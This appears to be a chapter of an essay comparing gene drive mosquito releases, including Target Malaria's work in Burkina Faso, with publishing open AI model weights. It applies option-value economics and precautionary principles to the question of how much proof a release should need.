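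In this design, the drive eventually disappears from the population because only sons can pass it on. If a share *q* of males carry it, the share among the next generation's males is *q* × (1 + *c*)/2, which is smaller than *q* unless conversion is perfect. With *c* at 0.9, the share falls by 5 per cent each generation, so about 36 per cent of the original share remains after 20 generations. Without conversion, the share would halve each generation and fall to about a millionth of its original level over the same period, so conversion makes the effect of each release last much longer.

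A third approach uses a drive that spreads only where its frequency is already above a threshold. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) modelled several such designs in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*. If the threshold were 30 per cent, for example, a few mosquitoes blown into the next country would not start an invasion there.

| Kind of mosquito | Effect | After releases stop |
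|---|---|---|
| Sterile male, no drive | Leaves no offspring | Gone within weeks |
| Male-biased, no drive | Fathers mostly sons | Fades over some generations |
| Male drive, female sterile | Daughters with the drive are sterile | Fades slowly |
| Threshold drive | Suppression or modification | Persists only where it is common enough |
| Self-sustaining homing drive | Suppression or modification | Keeps spreading |

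### Evidence from cages

The suppression drive closest to use also targets *Anopheles gambiae*. *A CRISPR-Cas9 Gene Drive System Targeting Female Reproduction in the Malaria Mosquito* (Hammond, Galizi and colleagues, 2015) describes drives aimed at three genes that females need to reproduce. Carriers passed the drives to between 91.4 and 99.6 per cent of their offspring. The team then tested one drive in a caged population. The drive spread as predicted for four generations, but from generation 8 the population was losing it because of resistance, according to a report on the *Second WIN International Conference*, a 2018 meeting on insect control.

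The same laboratory, at Imperial College London, next chose a gene called *doublesex*, which controls whether a mosquito develops as a male or a female. A female with two copies of the drive is sterile and cannot bite, but a female with one copy can still breed, which lets the drive spread. The gene's sequence hardly varies within the species, probably because most changes stop the gene from working. A mutation that blocked the drive would therefore also tend to leave females sterile.

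Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues tested this drive in two cages (*A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, 2018). Each cage started with 600 mosquitoes, including 150 males with one copy of the drive. Within 7 to 11 generations every mosquito had the drive, and both populations collapsed as egg production fell. Hammond and colleagues then tested the drive in large indoor cages, where mosquitoes of different ages lived together and could feed and mate more naturally (*Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, 2021). The drive eliminated those populations within a year, again without selecting for resistance.

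These results are strong evidence that the drive works as intended, but weaker evidence that resistance will not appear in the wild. Suppose, as an invented example, that one mosquito in 10 million develops a mutation that blocks the drive but leaves the targeted gene working. An experiment with 6,000 mosquitoes would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of producing one, while a wild population of 100 million would produce about ten every generation. Cage experiments also leave out predators, dry seasons, and the other species that share the mosquitoes' pools.

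### Why a small field trial is difficult

Researchers would normally move from cages to a small outdoor trial, but a self-sustaining drive might spread beyond the trial. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, modelled modification drives using performance reported by laboratories. Resistance stopped the drives from reaching every organism in a large population, but even the least effective drives usually invaded. Typical simulations added 15 organisms with the drive to a wild population of 500. The drive then spread to neighbouring populations even when very few organisms moved between them.

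Noble and colleagues conclude that self-propagating drives suit problems such as malaria, where the aim is to affect every wild population of the species, but are poorly suited to local pest control. Kevin Esvelt, who worked on that study and was among the first to propose CRISPR-based drives, applied the point to New Zealand's plan to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats. New Zealand's possums came from Australia, where the species is native and protected. In *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (2017), Esvelt and Gemmell warn of accidental spread in such cases and call for open international discussion before anyone builds a self-propagating drive for conservation.

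A gene drive against malaria is meant to spread widely. *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive* (North, Burt and Godfray, 2020) simulates a *doublesex* drive across a million square kilometres of West Africa. It predicts that mosquito numbers will settle about 95 per cent lower four years after releases begin, if resistance does not emerge and the drive causes no additional loss of fitness in its carriers. An area that size covers several countries, so a release that one government approved would soon affect people in other countries.

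### How assessors look for harm

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found too little evidence to support releasing gene drive organisms, but supported laboratory research and highly controlled field trials. Noble and colleagues later warned that such trials might lead to unintended spread. In 2020 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that its guidelines for genetically modified insects were a suitable basis for assessing gene drives but needed additions.

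WHO's guidance, first published in 2014 and updated in 2021, recommends testing modified mosquitoes in laboratory cages, then in confined field trials and staged open releases, and monitoring them once they are in use. *Detecting the population dynamics of an autosomal sex ratio distorter transgene* says the first phase should include large cages, simulated releases and models of the effect on wild populations. WHO's 2014 edition also proposed a safety standard under which modified mosquitoes should do no more harm to human health than wild ones, and no more harm to the environment than existing methods of mosquito control. This standard measures marginal risk, but its baseline does not become more dangerous with each new release, as it can when developers compare each open-weight model with the last.

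Assessors begin with problem formulation. They decide what to protect, such as human health or biodiversity, and write out each chain of events by which a release could harm it. *Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation* (Connolly, Mumford and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to simulated releases of the *doublesex* drive in West Africa. It identifies eight possible harms and 46 pathways leading to them. More than half of the pathways would end in more disease among people or animals.

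One worry is that another mosquito will take the place of *Anopheles gambiae*. The pathway from release to harm has five steps:

1. The drive spreads through wild *Anopheles gambiae*.
2. The population falls sharply.
3. Larvae of another species, which had competed for food in the same pools, survive in greater numbers.
4. The adults bite people and transmit a disease.
5. More people fall ill from that disease than would have done without the release.

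Assessors can test each step. For step 3, they can compare pools with and without *Anopheles gambiae* larvae. For step 4, they can look up which diseases the other species carries and how often it bites people. The harm occurs only if every step does. The first two steps are the purpose of the release, so the safety case has to show that at least one of the last three will fail. Connolly and colleagues found that 35 of the 46 pathways depended on how well the drive suppressed the population, so a more effective drive could also make many of the harms more likely.

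Suppose, with invented figures, that the last three steps have probabilities of 30, 20 and 10 per cent, each given the one before. The pathway then has a 0.6 per cent chance of ending in harm. If all 46 pathways had that probability and were independent, the chance of at least one harm would be 1 − 0.994⁴⁶, or about 24 per cent. Real pathways share steps and differ greatly in severity, so this is not an estimate of the actual risk. It shows why an assessor cannot dismiss each pathway as negligible without also considering their combined probability.

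The list may also be incomplete. Several of its compilers work at Imperial College London, which leads the main project to develop these mosquitoes, so their position is similar to that of an AI developer writing its own safety case. *Problem formulation for gene drive mosquitoes designed to reduce malaria transmission* provides some outside support. It reports that four consultations in Africa between 2016 and 2018 identified pathways very similar to those from an earlier workshop in Virginia, and infers that the choice of participants or location is unlikely to have hidden an important pathway. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the workshops all used the same method and were where many participants first heard about the technology.

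An environmental assessment does not answer every objection either. *Recommendations for environmental risk assessment of gene drive applications* accepts that some concerns fall outside biosafety and need other kinds of assessment. One such concern is whether the people who live with the mosquitoes have agreed to the release.

### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, the research project that Imperial leads, planned to release sterile males first, then fertile males that father mostly sons, and only then mosquitoes with a gene drive. The first two kinds have no drive and disappear from the wild by themselves. The first two stages would let the researchers practise breeding, releasing and tracking modified mosquitoes, and let regulators and villagers get used to making decisions about them.

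In July 2019 the project released about 6,400 genetically modified sterile males in Bana, a village in western Burkina Faso, after the national biosafety agency and the village had agreed. The researchers had marked the mosquitoes with coloured dust, and they recaptured some over the following weeks. The modified males survived less well and travelled less far than ordinary ones. These findings were useful to have before building the next strain, but they could not be used to predict how a drive would spread.

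The second stage began on 11 August 2025, when the project released male-biased mosquitoes in another village, Souroukoudingan. Campaigners in Burkina Faso had long opposed the work as risky and foreign-led. Within days of the release, officials sealed the project's laboratories, and on 22 August the military government ordered the project to end all activities in the country.

The government could stop the project because the work had reached only the second stage. The mosquitoes already outdoors would die out, and closing the laboratories prevented any more releases. If Target Malaria had released a self-sustaining drive that August, the same order would have closed the laboratories, but the drive would have kept spreading, perhaps into Mali and Côte d'Ivoire. A village, a regulator or a government can withdraw its agreement, but doing so after a drive release would have little effect.

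Work continues elsewhere in Africa. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) describes a gene drive mosquito that scientists built in Tanzania, and researchers there have kept their strains contained. Djibouti has released mosquitoes from the British company Oxitec since 2024. These have no gene drive, and their daughters die before adulthood. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine has since announced research there that should inform larger trials (*New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*).

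### Who has to agree

Nearly every country belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main treaty on protecting nature, but the United States does not. In November 2018 the treaty's members declined to ban gene drives and chose case-by-case evaluation with input from local communities, as Grens reported in *The Scientist*. Some people read the decision as permission to go ahead and others as a restriction. The text calls on governments to consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a sound risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, governments should also seek the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

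In 2024 the members added voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. Inter Press Service's *Biodiversity Meet Suggests New Guidelines on Synthetic Biology Amid Persisting Questions* (2024) quotes a member of the expert group that wrote the draft, who said almost all African delegations had accepted it that May. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) welcomed the guidance as balanced. The network promotes such research, so its approval is unsurprising, but the African delegations represent the countries with the most to gain and lose.

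Opponents have also sought a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. Members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rejected one at a congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports that they adopted a policy that observers see as support for deciding case by case. IUCN policies do not bind governments.

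The dispute continued through 2026. In a draft decision for the Convention's October meeting in Yerevan, the paragraph on precaution was still in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Delegates had yet to agree whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to be cautious, and whether to add "science-based". Third World Network, a critic of the technology, complained that commercial interests were promoting unverified benefits. Target Malaria emphasised the broad support for case-by-case assessment in *CBD SBSTTA-28*. The Yerevan meeting ended on 31 October with decisions on synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

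This leaves open how many countries must agree to a release. Suppose a drive could spread through 15 countries. If all of them had to consent, one government could deny the treatment to all its neighbours, and the chance of approval would be only 21 per cent even if each country had an independent 90 per cent chance of consenting. If any country could go ahead alone, the most enthusiastic one would decide for everybody, and the chance of a release would be 79 per cent even if each had just an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting it. A regional body that could approve a release by a large majority would avoid both extremes, though a country that voted against it would still receive the mosquitoes.

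### Remedies after release

Some researchers hope to make a drive reversible by releasing a second "reversal drive" that would spread through the same population, cut the first drive and replace it. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that this would leave the Cas9 system in the wild population and add more synthetic DNA, so the mosquitoes would not return to their original state. The second drive would also need its own safety case, which would probably have to be written quickly.

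Another remedy uses mosquitoes bred to make AcrIIA4, a protein that blocks Cas9 without cutting DNA. *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* (2024) reports that these mosquitoes stopped the *doublesex* drive from spreading in large cages. This is the most encouraging evidence for any remedy, but in a cage the researchers know where the drive is and can reach every part of the population.

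Outdoors, the remedy has to catch up with a drive that is still spreading. If a drive advances 5 kilometres a month in every direction and people notice a problem after two years, it already covers about 45,000 square kilometres. After four years it covers about 181,000, because the area grows with the square of the time. If the drive has eliminated the mosquitoes in the middle, none are left there to inherit the remedy, and people would have to reintroduce wild ones. Stopping a drive also doesn't undo the harm its spread has already done to other species.

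Daisy-chain drives would have a limit on their spread built in before release. Such a drive has several parts, for example A, B and C. C helps B to spread, and B helps A, which has the useful effect. Nothing helps C, so ordinary inheritance dilutes it. Once C is rare, B stops spreading, and then A does too. The design could allow a real local trial, but nobody has tested a daisy-chain drive in the field. Its inventors also recognise that a rare genetic rearrangement could let one part copy itself, making the drive self-sustaining. Self-limiting designs also need more mosquitoes and repeated releases, which could be expensive across a continent.

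A safety case for a self-sustaining drive should therefore hold without relying on any remedy, just as a nuclear waste repository must be safe without future guards. Anti-drive mosquitoes would still be worth breeding in advance as extra protection.

### Deaths during a delay

Waiting for better evidence can lead to deaths that a release would have prevented, a problem that a waste company seldom faces. Suppose a drive had an even chance of working and would then prevent a fifth of malaria deaths. At 610,000 deaths a year, each year of delay would lead to an expected 0.5 × 0.2 × 610,000, or 61,000, additional deaths. Existing methods may not prevent those deaths. Malaria Consortium's *Exploring the Future of Vector Control* (2026) quotes a speaker who calls insecticide resistance the biggest reason that progress has stalled since 2015. It also notes that bed nets and indoor spraying do not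 protect people outdoors.

But the harm from delay depends on how well other malaria control methods work in the meantime. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports about 3,500 malaria deaths in the country in 2024 and just under 2,000 in 2025, the year its government expelled Target Malaria. Malaria Consortium credits the drop to the combined work of everyone involved in malaria control, none of which used a gene drive. One year in one country doesn't establish a trend, and official counts miss many deaths. Still, a developer who multiplies today's annual death toll by the years of delay will overestimate the deaths from delay if other methods are improving, and underestimate them if resistance is making those methods less effective.

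The estimate also assumes that the drive is ready to release. In 2026, mosquitoes carrying it were still kept in cages, and some of the consultation that critics want could happen during research that is needed anyway. Waiting for consultation would lead to more deaths only if it held up a release that would work.

### What carries over to published weights

Target Malaria's stages are a good example to follow because each of the first two would have ended by itself if something had gone wrong. An AI developer can similarly offer a model on its own servers first. In both fields, though, the last step differs in kind from the earlier ones. Sterile males could not show how a gene drive would spread, and a hosted trial shows little about what people will do with weights they can retrain. A developer should state which parts of its safety case the earlier stages could have proved wrong and which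 nobody can test before release.

Built-in limits transfer less well to open-weight models. The self-limiting drive fades because of how mosquitoes inherit genes, and mosquitoes can't deliberately remove the limit. A developer could publish a model with an expiry date in its software, but any competent user could delete that date.

Developers of open-weight models have no equivalent of the Convention's rules on consent. A model published in California or Hangzhou is available almost everywhere the same day, whereas a gene drive would take years to cross West Africa, giving neighbouring countries some time to object. Asking everyone affected is impossible in either case. But a model developer could notify governments, hospitals and DNA screening providers several months before a release, publish its reasons, and answer objections before the decision is final. It should consult people who would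 benefit as well as those at risk, since a laboratory in a poor country may have as much to lose if the model is withheld as if it is released.

The comparison fails because gene drives and AI models spread differently. Biologists can measure a drive's conversion rate and its harm to carriers in caged mosquitoes, then estimate how fast it will spread. A model's spread depends on its price, usefulness and reputation, and there is no equivalent experiment for these. However, people respond to laws, so a government can discourage companies from hosting a banned model by fining them. It cannot stop *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes from crossing a border.

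Random mutations usually break a gene drive, and natural selection favours mosquitoes that resist it, whereas people alter a model on purpose, keep the versions that work best for them and can always return to the original. Gene drive assessors can also begin every pathway from the same few biological changes. A published model can become part of almost any project, so a list of 46 pathways would cover only a small fraction of the possibilities.

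People sometimes spread biological agents deliberately. In 1997, after New Zealand's government refused to approve a virus that kills rabbits, farmers smuggled it in and spread it themselves. A gene drive assessment should allow for people who might do the same with modified mosquitoes, but with published weights, every copy exists because a person decided to make it.

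## Irreversibility and the value of waiting: how much proof a release should need

Target Malaria could stop after its second stage, and Finland can change its mind until it seals the tunnels. An act that nobody can undo ends such chances, and economists have worked out what they are worth. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) compared developing land now with preserving it for the time being. The French economist Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. The owner of an old forest can still clear it next year, but cannot bring it back after clearing it. Clearing it now therefore has the extra cost of losing the chance to decide after learning what the forest is worth.

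### Option value

Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value". Let *X* be the net value of acting in the second period, which nobody knows yet. Someone who will know *X* by then will act only if it is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*X*, 0)], where E is the average over the possibilities. Someone who will learn nothing has to decide on the average alone, so waiting is worth max(E[*X*], 0). The value of learning is the difference:

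E[max(*X*, 0)] − max(E[*X*], 0)

This is never negative, but it is zero if *X* has the same sign in every case, because then no discovery would change the decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the result does not depend on the decision-maker disliking risk, so someone who cares only about the average outcome has the same reason to wait.

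Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can build a factory this year or next holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price, and it uses up that option when it builds.

### A model that may be dangerous

An invented example shows how this applies to weights. A model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 0.1 probability that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it in either period causes harm of 150. Publishing now has an expected value of 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which approves anything with a positive expected value, would favour release.

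Suppose instead that the developer waits one period and learns whether the model is safe. If it is, the developer publishes it and the benefit is 10; if not, the developer keeps the weights and the result is zero. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the value of publishing now, even though that value is positive.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares two ways economists measure the advantage of waiting. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. In the example it is 9, because an uninformed developer would not publish in the second period, when release is worth 10 − 15 = −5. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is how much the best plan that allows waiting beats the best now-or-never plan, which is 9 − 5 = 4. Traeger shows that the two measures can differ, as they do here, although Fisher had argued that they were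 equivalent. Both lead to the same decision if used correctly, which means comparing the 9 with the 5 from releasing now, and the 4 with zero.

### How much the wait has to teach

The developer may wait and learn nothing. If it learns the truth only with probability *q*, waiting is worth 9*q*, which exceeds 5 only when *q* is above 5/9 (about 56 per cent). The OECD makes the same point in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which says that waiting has this value only if there is a chance to gather new information, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. A developer who delays a release should therefore say what it expects to find out and which findings would stop the release.

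Tests can also give false reassurance. Suppose testers always recognise a safe model but miss a share *e* of dangerous ones. Each dangerous model they miss causes a net loss of 140, so waiting is worth 9 − 14*e*. If they miss three in ten, waiting is worth 4.8, slightly less than publishing at once.

Some of the most useful things a developer can learn by waiting concern methods that nobody has invented yet. Meta published its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. In early 2025, researchers showed that about a thousand worked examples could teach an existing model to reason through problems at length. A developer who had waited until then could have tested its model with the new method before deciding whether to release it.

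The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that waiting can also be worthwhile if the release becomes safer in the meantime, even if nothing is learned. In the example, a later release would be worth more than 5 only if defenders cut the possible harm from 150 to below 50.

### When a rival may publish anyway

Now suppose that, with probability *r*, a rival publishes an equal model in the first period whatever the developer does. If the rival publishes, the developer's own release adds no harm. Publishing now is therefore worth 20 − 15(1 − *r*), or 5 + 15*r*. A developer that waits gets 10 if the rival publishes, because it can then publish without adding harm, and 9 on average if the rival does not. Waiting is worth 10*r* + 9(1 − *r*), or 9 + *r*. Publishing now is worth more than waiting when *r* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

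That result depends on a generous assumption, which is that users benefit just as much from a second model as from the first. If the rival's model is good enough to make the developer's harm redundant, it probably makes much of the benefit redundant too. Let *b* be the share of the benefit that remains. Publishing now is then worth 5(1 − *r*) + 20*br* and waiting 9(1 − *r*) + 10*br*, so publishing wins only when *r* is above 4/(4 + 10*b*):

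| Share of benefit that remains | Chance of a rival release above which publishing now is better |
|---|---|
| All | 29 per cent |
| Half | 44 per cent |
| One tenth | 80 per cent |
| None | Never |

A developer who argues that its model adds little risk because a rival's is already available should discount the model's benefits for the same reason. The argument from benefits remains strong if the model can do something the rival's cannot, such as run on a cheap laptop or handle a neglected language, provided that the same feature does not also help attackers.

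### What the example leaves out

The example has only two periods, so a delay of one period loses half the benefits. If the benefits lasted ten periods and the harm stayed at 150, publishing at once would be worth 85 and waiting 81, because even a dangerous model would eventually do a lot of good. If the harm also grew with time, as it might when better tools become available, waiting could be worth more again.

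A late benefit may also be worth less than an early one. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing now is worth 1 on average. Waiting to learn the outcome before investing is worth 1.5 on average, but that value comes one period later, so waiting is better only if a benefit then is worth more than two-thirds of the same benefit today. Models go out of date quickly, so a company that delays a release by six months could easily lose more than a third of the model's commercial value. Society loses less, because users can turn to whatever has replaced the model.

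However, a developer can usually host the model before publishing the weights, whereas the example assumes that nobody can use it until then. If hosting provides half the benefit and prevents the harm, the first period brings 5 and the second brings 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. Waiting is then worth 14.5, almost three times as much as publishing now. Hosting is less valuable to people who cannot send their data abroad or afford the fees, so the share of the benefit it provides depends on who needs the model.

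In practice, a developer also has options between publishing and waiting, such as publishing a smaller version or giving the weights to selected researchers. Economists have found that irreversibility does not always favour waiting when people can choose how much to do. Nobody knows the real values of the 0.1 and the 150. A developer cannot use the example to decide whether to publish, but it shows which estimates a safety case should state and defend.

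### Who should have to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence has to be. Both matter a lot for published weights because the evidence is usually inconclusive.

Raman and colleagues would require developers to demonstrate safety before release, and they say governments need enough expertise to check developers' claims. They expect companies to compete to write the best safety case, since a good one would reassure customers and reduce liability. That may happen for models sold to banks and hospitals, but it seems less likely for weights that anyone can download for free, because few users will read the case.

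A better reason is that the developer knows most about the model and decides when to publish, while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose the developer in the example counts all the benefits but only a share *s* of the harm. Publishing now is then worth 20 − 15*s* to it, compared with 9 from waiting. It would therefore publish at once if *s* were below 11/15, or about 73 per cent, even though everyone together would be better off if it waited. A developer can also be biased towards waiting, because a company that gives a model away may receive only a small part of the benefit. In either case, the calculation needs outside review, as an expiry date does.

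If critics had the burden of proof, they would have to show that a model was dangerous without having seen it. Özcan and colleagues warn that, without systematic tracking, people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. They also note that one company can publish a model with hardly any evaluation, even if another company would consider it too dangerous to publish.

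A sensible compromise is to let developers publish models freely below a certain level of dangerous capability and make them prove safety above it. Requiring proof for every model would be excessive, since most open models are too weak to do serious harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, takes roughly this view. It argues that decisions about weights should follow from "rigorous cost-benefit analysis, not an ideological commitment" to openness, and calls for independent evaluation of models that may have dangerous skills. It also says that publishing any model that can create weapons of mass destruction is irresponsible, and gives expert-level virology as an example.

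### How confidence should rise with severity

The example also shows how much confidence a release needs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous and *D* the harm it would cause if it is. With benefits of 10 in each period, publishing now is worth 20 − *pD* and waiting to learn the truth is worth 10(1 − *p*). Publishing now is better only if *p* is below 10/(*D* − 10). The ordinary rule, which ignores the option to wait, allows publication at any *p* below 20/*D*.

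| Harm if dangerous | Highest acceptable *p*, ordinary rule | Highest acceptable *p*, if waiting reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13 per cent | 7.1 per cent |
| 1,500 | 1.3 per cent | 0.67 per cent |
| 15,000 | 0.13 per cent | 0.067 per cent |

If the harm is ten times greater, the highest acceptable probability of it is roughly a tenth as large. The option to wait makes the standard about twice as strict here, and much stricter if the delay is short compared with the model's useful life. Suppose the benefits last ten periods and the harm is 1,500. Under the ordinary rule, the developer can publish if the probability of harm is at most 6.7 per cent. But a developer who could learn within one period whether the release would cause that harm should publish now only if the probability is below about 0.7 per cent, because waiting gives up only a tenth of the benefits and can avoid a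 large, permanent loss.

For the worst harms, much of the risk may come from a possible mistake in the safety case itself. Suppose a case concludes that the chance of danger is 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of danger is 10 per cent. The overall chance is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. More tests of the same kind would hardly change this figure, but an independent team that tried to find the mistake could change it a lot.

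No developer can be completely certain that a release is safe, so requiring certainty would amount to a ban. A regulator would need a standard short of certainty, such as the "reasonable expectation" that American rules require for nuclear waste, and would have to specify how confident a developer must be for each level of harm.

### Precautionary principles and their critics

Precautionary principles are rules for acting before the evidence is complete. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use one to argue that governments have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the principle requires. The duty they describe falls on governments and concerns AI in general, so it supports regulating dangerous releases but doesn't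 settle which ones a government should stop.

The stronger versions of the precautionary principle place the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and call for regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. Their best-known critic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that such a rule "leads in no direction at all". Doing nothing also carries risks, so the rule forbids both action and inaction. For open weights, it would forbid publication because someone might build a weapon, and forbid withholding because a hospital might lack a tool to defend itself.

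Sunstein later proposed narrower principles that avoid some of this difficulty. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) says that regulators who face an irreversible harm, and do not know how large or likely it is, should pay for the option to prevent it later, but no more than that option is worth. This is Arrow and Fisher's argument in the form of a legal rule.

The other principle covers catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends precautions against the worst case for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a very large loss matters, even at a low probability. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Risk, where people know the probabilities, also differs from uncertainty, where they do not.

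All three grounds apply to a model that might help someone start a pandemic. The expected loss may be large even if an attack is unlikely, a company that delays release bears the cost immediately, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability. But under uncertainty people may compare only the worst cases, and almost any technology has a terrible one. The principle is useful only if it requires a plausible route to the catastrophe, which testers can look for, and some evidence that the precaution would block it.

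The argument for waiting is also less decisive if withholding the model could lead to a catastrophe. In the example, waiting is worth 9 and publishing is worth 5. If waiting carried a 2 per cent chance of a permanent loss of 200, its value would fall by 4, making it equal to publishing.

### What delay can cost permanently

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. When a patient dies for lack of a tool, that death is as permanent as one caused by an attack. So are the deaths from malaria that occur while a gene drive awaits approval. It is more useful to ask how far people could later repair the damage, and at what cost.

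Delaying a release could permanently concentrate power. If only a few companies and governments hold the best models, they may use them to entrench their position, and a later release might come too late to matter. Gomes argues that falling prices don't solve this, because a country with cheap access through a foreign provider still depends on that provider. Prices have fallen quickly, and running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes is right about dependence, but a country that has lost access for six months can usually regain it. Concentrated power is a much stronger argument against a permanent ban on open weights than against a short delay for one model, though many short delays could add up.

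Gomes also distinguishes between restrictions that come with alternatives and restrictions that don't. If a government or company offers subsidised access to a monitored model, fewer people will turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised tools. Such a programme reduces the downsides of waiting, so a developer who proposes a long delay has good reason to help pay for one.

The economic benefits of openness are large but hard to attribute to any one release. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2 per cent of GDP worldwide. Neither figure measures the benefits of open-weight models, and delaying one model by a few months would lose only a tiny part of either amount.

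### Whether delay holds back defenders more than attackers

A delay may also deprive defenders of a tool that attackers already have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically with three groups: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and ordinary defenders. Sophisticated attackers may steal the weights or get a similar model elsewhere. If a group finds a substitute at rate λ, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). A release at that point adds that much to the group's access.

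Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, about 61 per cent of those attackers would have the capability, compared with 50 per cent of defenders. Publishing at the start would have made a difference to the other 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders, so it would have helped defenders more. Opportunistic attackers, however, have hardly any other way to get the capability, so a release makes almost all the difference for them.

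These rates are assumptions, and Commey stresses that the results depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Each of the four policies in the study, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, is best under some of these assumptions. Commey also treats irreversibility as a one-off loss rather than calculating what a developer might learn by waiting, so the model can complement but not replace the option-value argument. It also allows for one-off losses from controlled access, such as political capture of the provider, but the baseline sets them at zero.

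The compromise is to give selected defenders the model first. This works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the attackers' rate. Suppose that defenders need six months on average, an invented figure, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate. A two-week head start like Z.ai's would then succeed only 7 per cent of the time, and a six-month one 52 per cent. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 68 per cent of the time, because some attackers would find a substitute first.

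*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also favours giving defenders early access. It treats the release of successive closed models as a game and finds that welfare depends on the capability gap between defenders and attackers, not on how capable the models are. For Claude Mythos Preview, early access was the best choice at every cost the paper considered, which matches what Anthropic did. But a panel of language models acting as experts supplied the game's estimates, so the result is weak support for Anthropic's decision.

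### Lessons that only a release can teach

Some things are hard to learn while the weights are private. Outsiders may find uses and weaknesses that the developer never considered, and nobody can observe how people retrain a model they do not have. In the example, publishing now would be better than waiting if the lessons from release were worth more than 4 to later decisions.

This is a good argument for publishing weaker models, where a mistake would do limited harm and the lessons may still apply to stronger ones, but a poor one for publishing a model that is among the most capable at a dangerous skill. Thousands of open models are already available to study, so the developer would have to name something that researchers can't learn from any of them, and explain why a trial with selected researchers would not be enough to learn it either.
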